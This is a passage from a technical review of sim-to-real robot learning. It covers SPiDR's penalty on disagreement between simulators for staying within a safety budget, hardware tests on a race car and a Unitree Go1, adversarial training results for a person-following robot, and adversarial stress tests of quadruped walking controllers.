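It is also unclear how the policy recognized pedestrians. In simulation, the pedestrians and vehicles on the rough map barely overlapped their true positions. When the researchers replayed recorded images from the stop-sign situation, the policy lowered its desired speed only from 32.4 to 30.0 kilometres per hour at the hazard. Both speeds are above the van's limit, so this change alone would not have slowed the van. The researchers note that replaying single images only approximates real driving, but the result still doesn't explain the successful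 stops.

In four simulated towns not used in training, the success rate fell to between 0 and 10%, with or without the adaptations. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the road tests as a proof of concept.

### Penalizing disagreement between simulators

A robot can complete its task and still come too close to an obstacle or strain its joints. SPiDR treats these safety costs separately from the reward. The designer sets a budget $d$, and training searches for the policy with the highest return among those whose total cost $C(\pi)$ is at most $d$. In simulation, SPiDR kept an arm within its joint limits more often than ordinary randomization did.

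Domain randomization normally applies the budget to the average cost over all simulators, which can hide a dangerous one. If a policy costs 2 in nine simulators and 60 in a tenth, its average of 7.8 satisfies a budget of 10, but the real robot may resemble the tenth. The bound that As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, derive allows for this and for errors that all the simulators share:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D_W(P_\xi, P_{\text{real}})(s,a)\big].$$

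The first term is the average cost in simulation. In the second, $D_W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart the simulated and real next states are, and $L_C$ limits how quickly the future cost changes with the state. Nobody can calculate the second term without real data. SPiDR therefore replaces it with the disagreement among $n$ simulators:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_j \operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big),$$

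where $s'_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th component of the next state that simulator $i$ predicts. At each training step:

1. The policy chooses an action in one of the randomized simulators.
2. The other simulators compute the next state for the same state and action.
3. The program adds the variance of their predictions, multiplied by $\lambda$, to the recorded cost.
4. An ordinary algorithm for constrained problems updates the policy with the increased cost.

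Suppose four simulators predict a car's next speed. On a straight road, they predict 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 metres per second, with a variance of 0.005. In a sharp turn, they predict 1.0, 1.8, 2.2 and 3.0, with a variance of 0.52. The turn adds about 100 times as much cost, so the policy learns to avoid it or take it differently. In the paper's simulated tests, eight simulators were enough to keep the cost within the budget, and training took only slightly longer than with ordinary randomization.

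The safety guarantee holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the true error term. Disagreement between simulators can't reveal an effect that all of them lack. If none of them models tyre slip, their predictions may match perfectly for a turn in which the real car would skid. The theory covers this with a separate term for the remaining mismatch, which the designer can't measure in simulation. Still, when the team trained a simulated race car without tyre forces and tested it with them, SPiDR was the only method to stay within the budget, so disagreement can be a useful warning even for effects that the simulators leave out.

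### SPiDR on a race car and a quadruped

The hardware tests used a small remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, which had to follow speed commands. The Go1 received a penalty of 1 for each step in which any joint was in the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can collide with each other. The researchers trained five policies per method and tested each policy five times on the car or ten times on the Go1.

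SPiDR stayed within the budget on both robots. Domain randomization exceeded it by a wide margin on both, although its policies had met the same budget in simulation. Both methods trained under the cost constraint, so the penalty for disagreement probably explains the difference. The drawer experiment with the simulated arm lacked this control.

The penalty did not make the robots worse at their tasks. The car trained with ordinary randomization often overshot the goal, while the slower SPiDR car did not. On the Go1, the rewards of both methods dropped by a similar amount between simulation and reality. With RAMU, which uses a pessimistic value estimate but was trained in a single simulator, the Go1 completed only 12% of its trials and fell in the others.

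The team also tested whether a stricter budget could replace the penalty. On the real race car it could not, even with a training budget of zero, partly because the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met that budget. Widening the range of simulated throttle settings didn't make ordinary randomization safe either, though the team tested this only in simulation.

The transfer was not strictly zero-shot, because the penalty weight $\lambda$ was not set entirely in simulation. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large $\lambda$ and lowering it on the real robot until the cost is close to the budget. They argue that the first run is already safe and that later ones only improve performance. This is reasonable if the first value is large enough, but choosing it requires some knowledge of how inaccurate the simulator is.

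### When adversarial training made a robot worse

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) report the clearest negative result in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*. Their wheeled robot follows a person at about one metre. One network recognizes hand gestures that switch the robot on and off, and another maps 541 lidar readings to one of seven movements. Both networks learned from labelled examples, not by reinforcement learning.

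The researchers required the lidar network never to choose to drive forward when an object was less than 20 centimetres ahead. They enforced this with interval bounds over a specified set of readings. At level 1, the set contains cases with at least three adjacent short readings. At level 2, one short reading is enough, and level 3 also allows larger values for the other readings.

For the gesture network, they used single-step attacks during training. These attacks changed each pixel by up to 1 or 2 steps on the 0–255 scale. The robot then went through seven test scenarios with each network:

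| Network and training | Validation accuracy | Result in seven scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar, standard | 84.7% | 7 completed |
| Lidar, level 1 | 76.8% | 5 completed |
| Lidar, level 2 | 73.4% | 4 completed |
| Lidar, level 3 | 53.2% | 0 completed |
| Gestures, standard | 98.4% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures, up to 1 step | 92.8% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures, up to 2 steps | 71.9% | 18 misread gestures |

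Only the standard lidar network completed every scenario, but a suitable attack could make it drive towards a large object 10 centimetres away. The certified networks were immune to this attack. At levels 1 and 2, they failed only while driving forward, which suggests that the ban on forward commands also affected situations where driving forward was safe.

The paper's title is broader than this evidence. With seven scenarios per network, the drop from seven to five could be due to chance, though the drop to zero could not. The scenarios contained no attacks, so they show only how much the protection reduces performance without attacks. The training methods may have made this loss larger than necessary. At level 3, the lidar network reached only 57.3% accuracy on its own training data. For the gesture network, the researchers retrained only the last few layers, which leaves the sensitivity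 of the earlier layers unchanged.

In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tried newer training methods on three tasks, including simulated driving. These methods improved the trade-off somewhat, but the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude.

Reinforcement learning policies trained against disturbances do not always perform worse in undisturbed conditions. The D'Claw policy trained against altered joint commands still turned the real object in every undisturbed attempt, and the model cars trained against an adversary on both observations and commands were no slower than those trained without disturbances. These policies learned from the consequences of their actions, whereas the gesture network had to give one correct label for every altered image.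 But the tasks also differ in difficulty and type of disturbance, so reinforcement learning may not be the reason for the different results.

### A quadruped that passed 1,000 tests

Ordinary trials can also miss a weakness. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied learned walking controllers for four-legged robots. Standard tests found no failures in 1,000 trials, but an adversary trained to find damaging sequences of small disturbances caused a failure every time.

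These results don't conflict. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the failure rate under standard test conditions is probably below 0.3%, but the adversary looks for conditions that those tests almost never produce, such as a push that arrives just as the robot is recovering from an awkward command. The tests on real vehicles also rarely produce such conditions, because the Delaware team varied group sizes and starting times at random and the van repeated three fixed situations.

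Shi and colleagues also tried their attacks on a real robot and confirmed that the weakness was not just an error in the simulator. They then used the failures the adversary found to make the original controller more robust.
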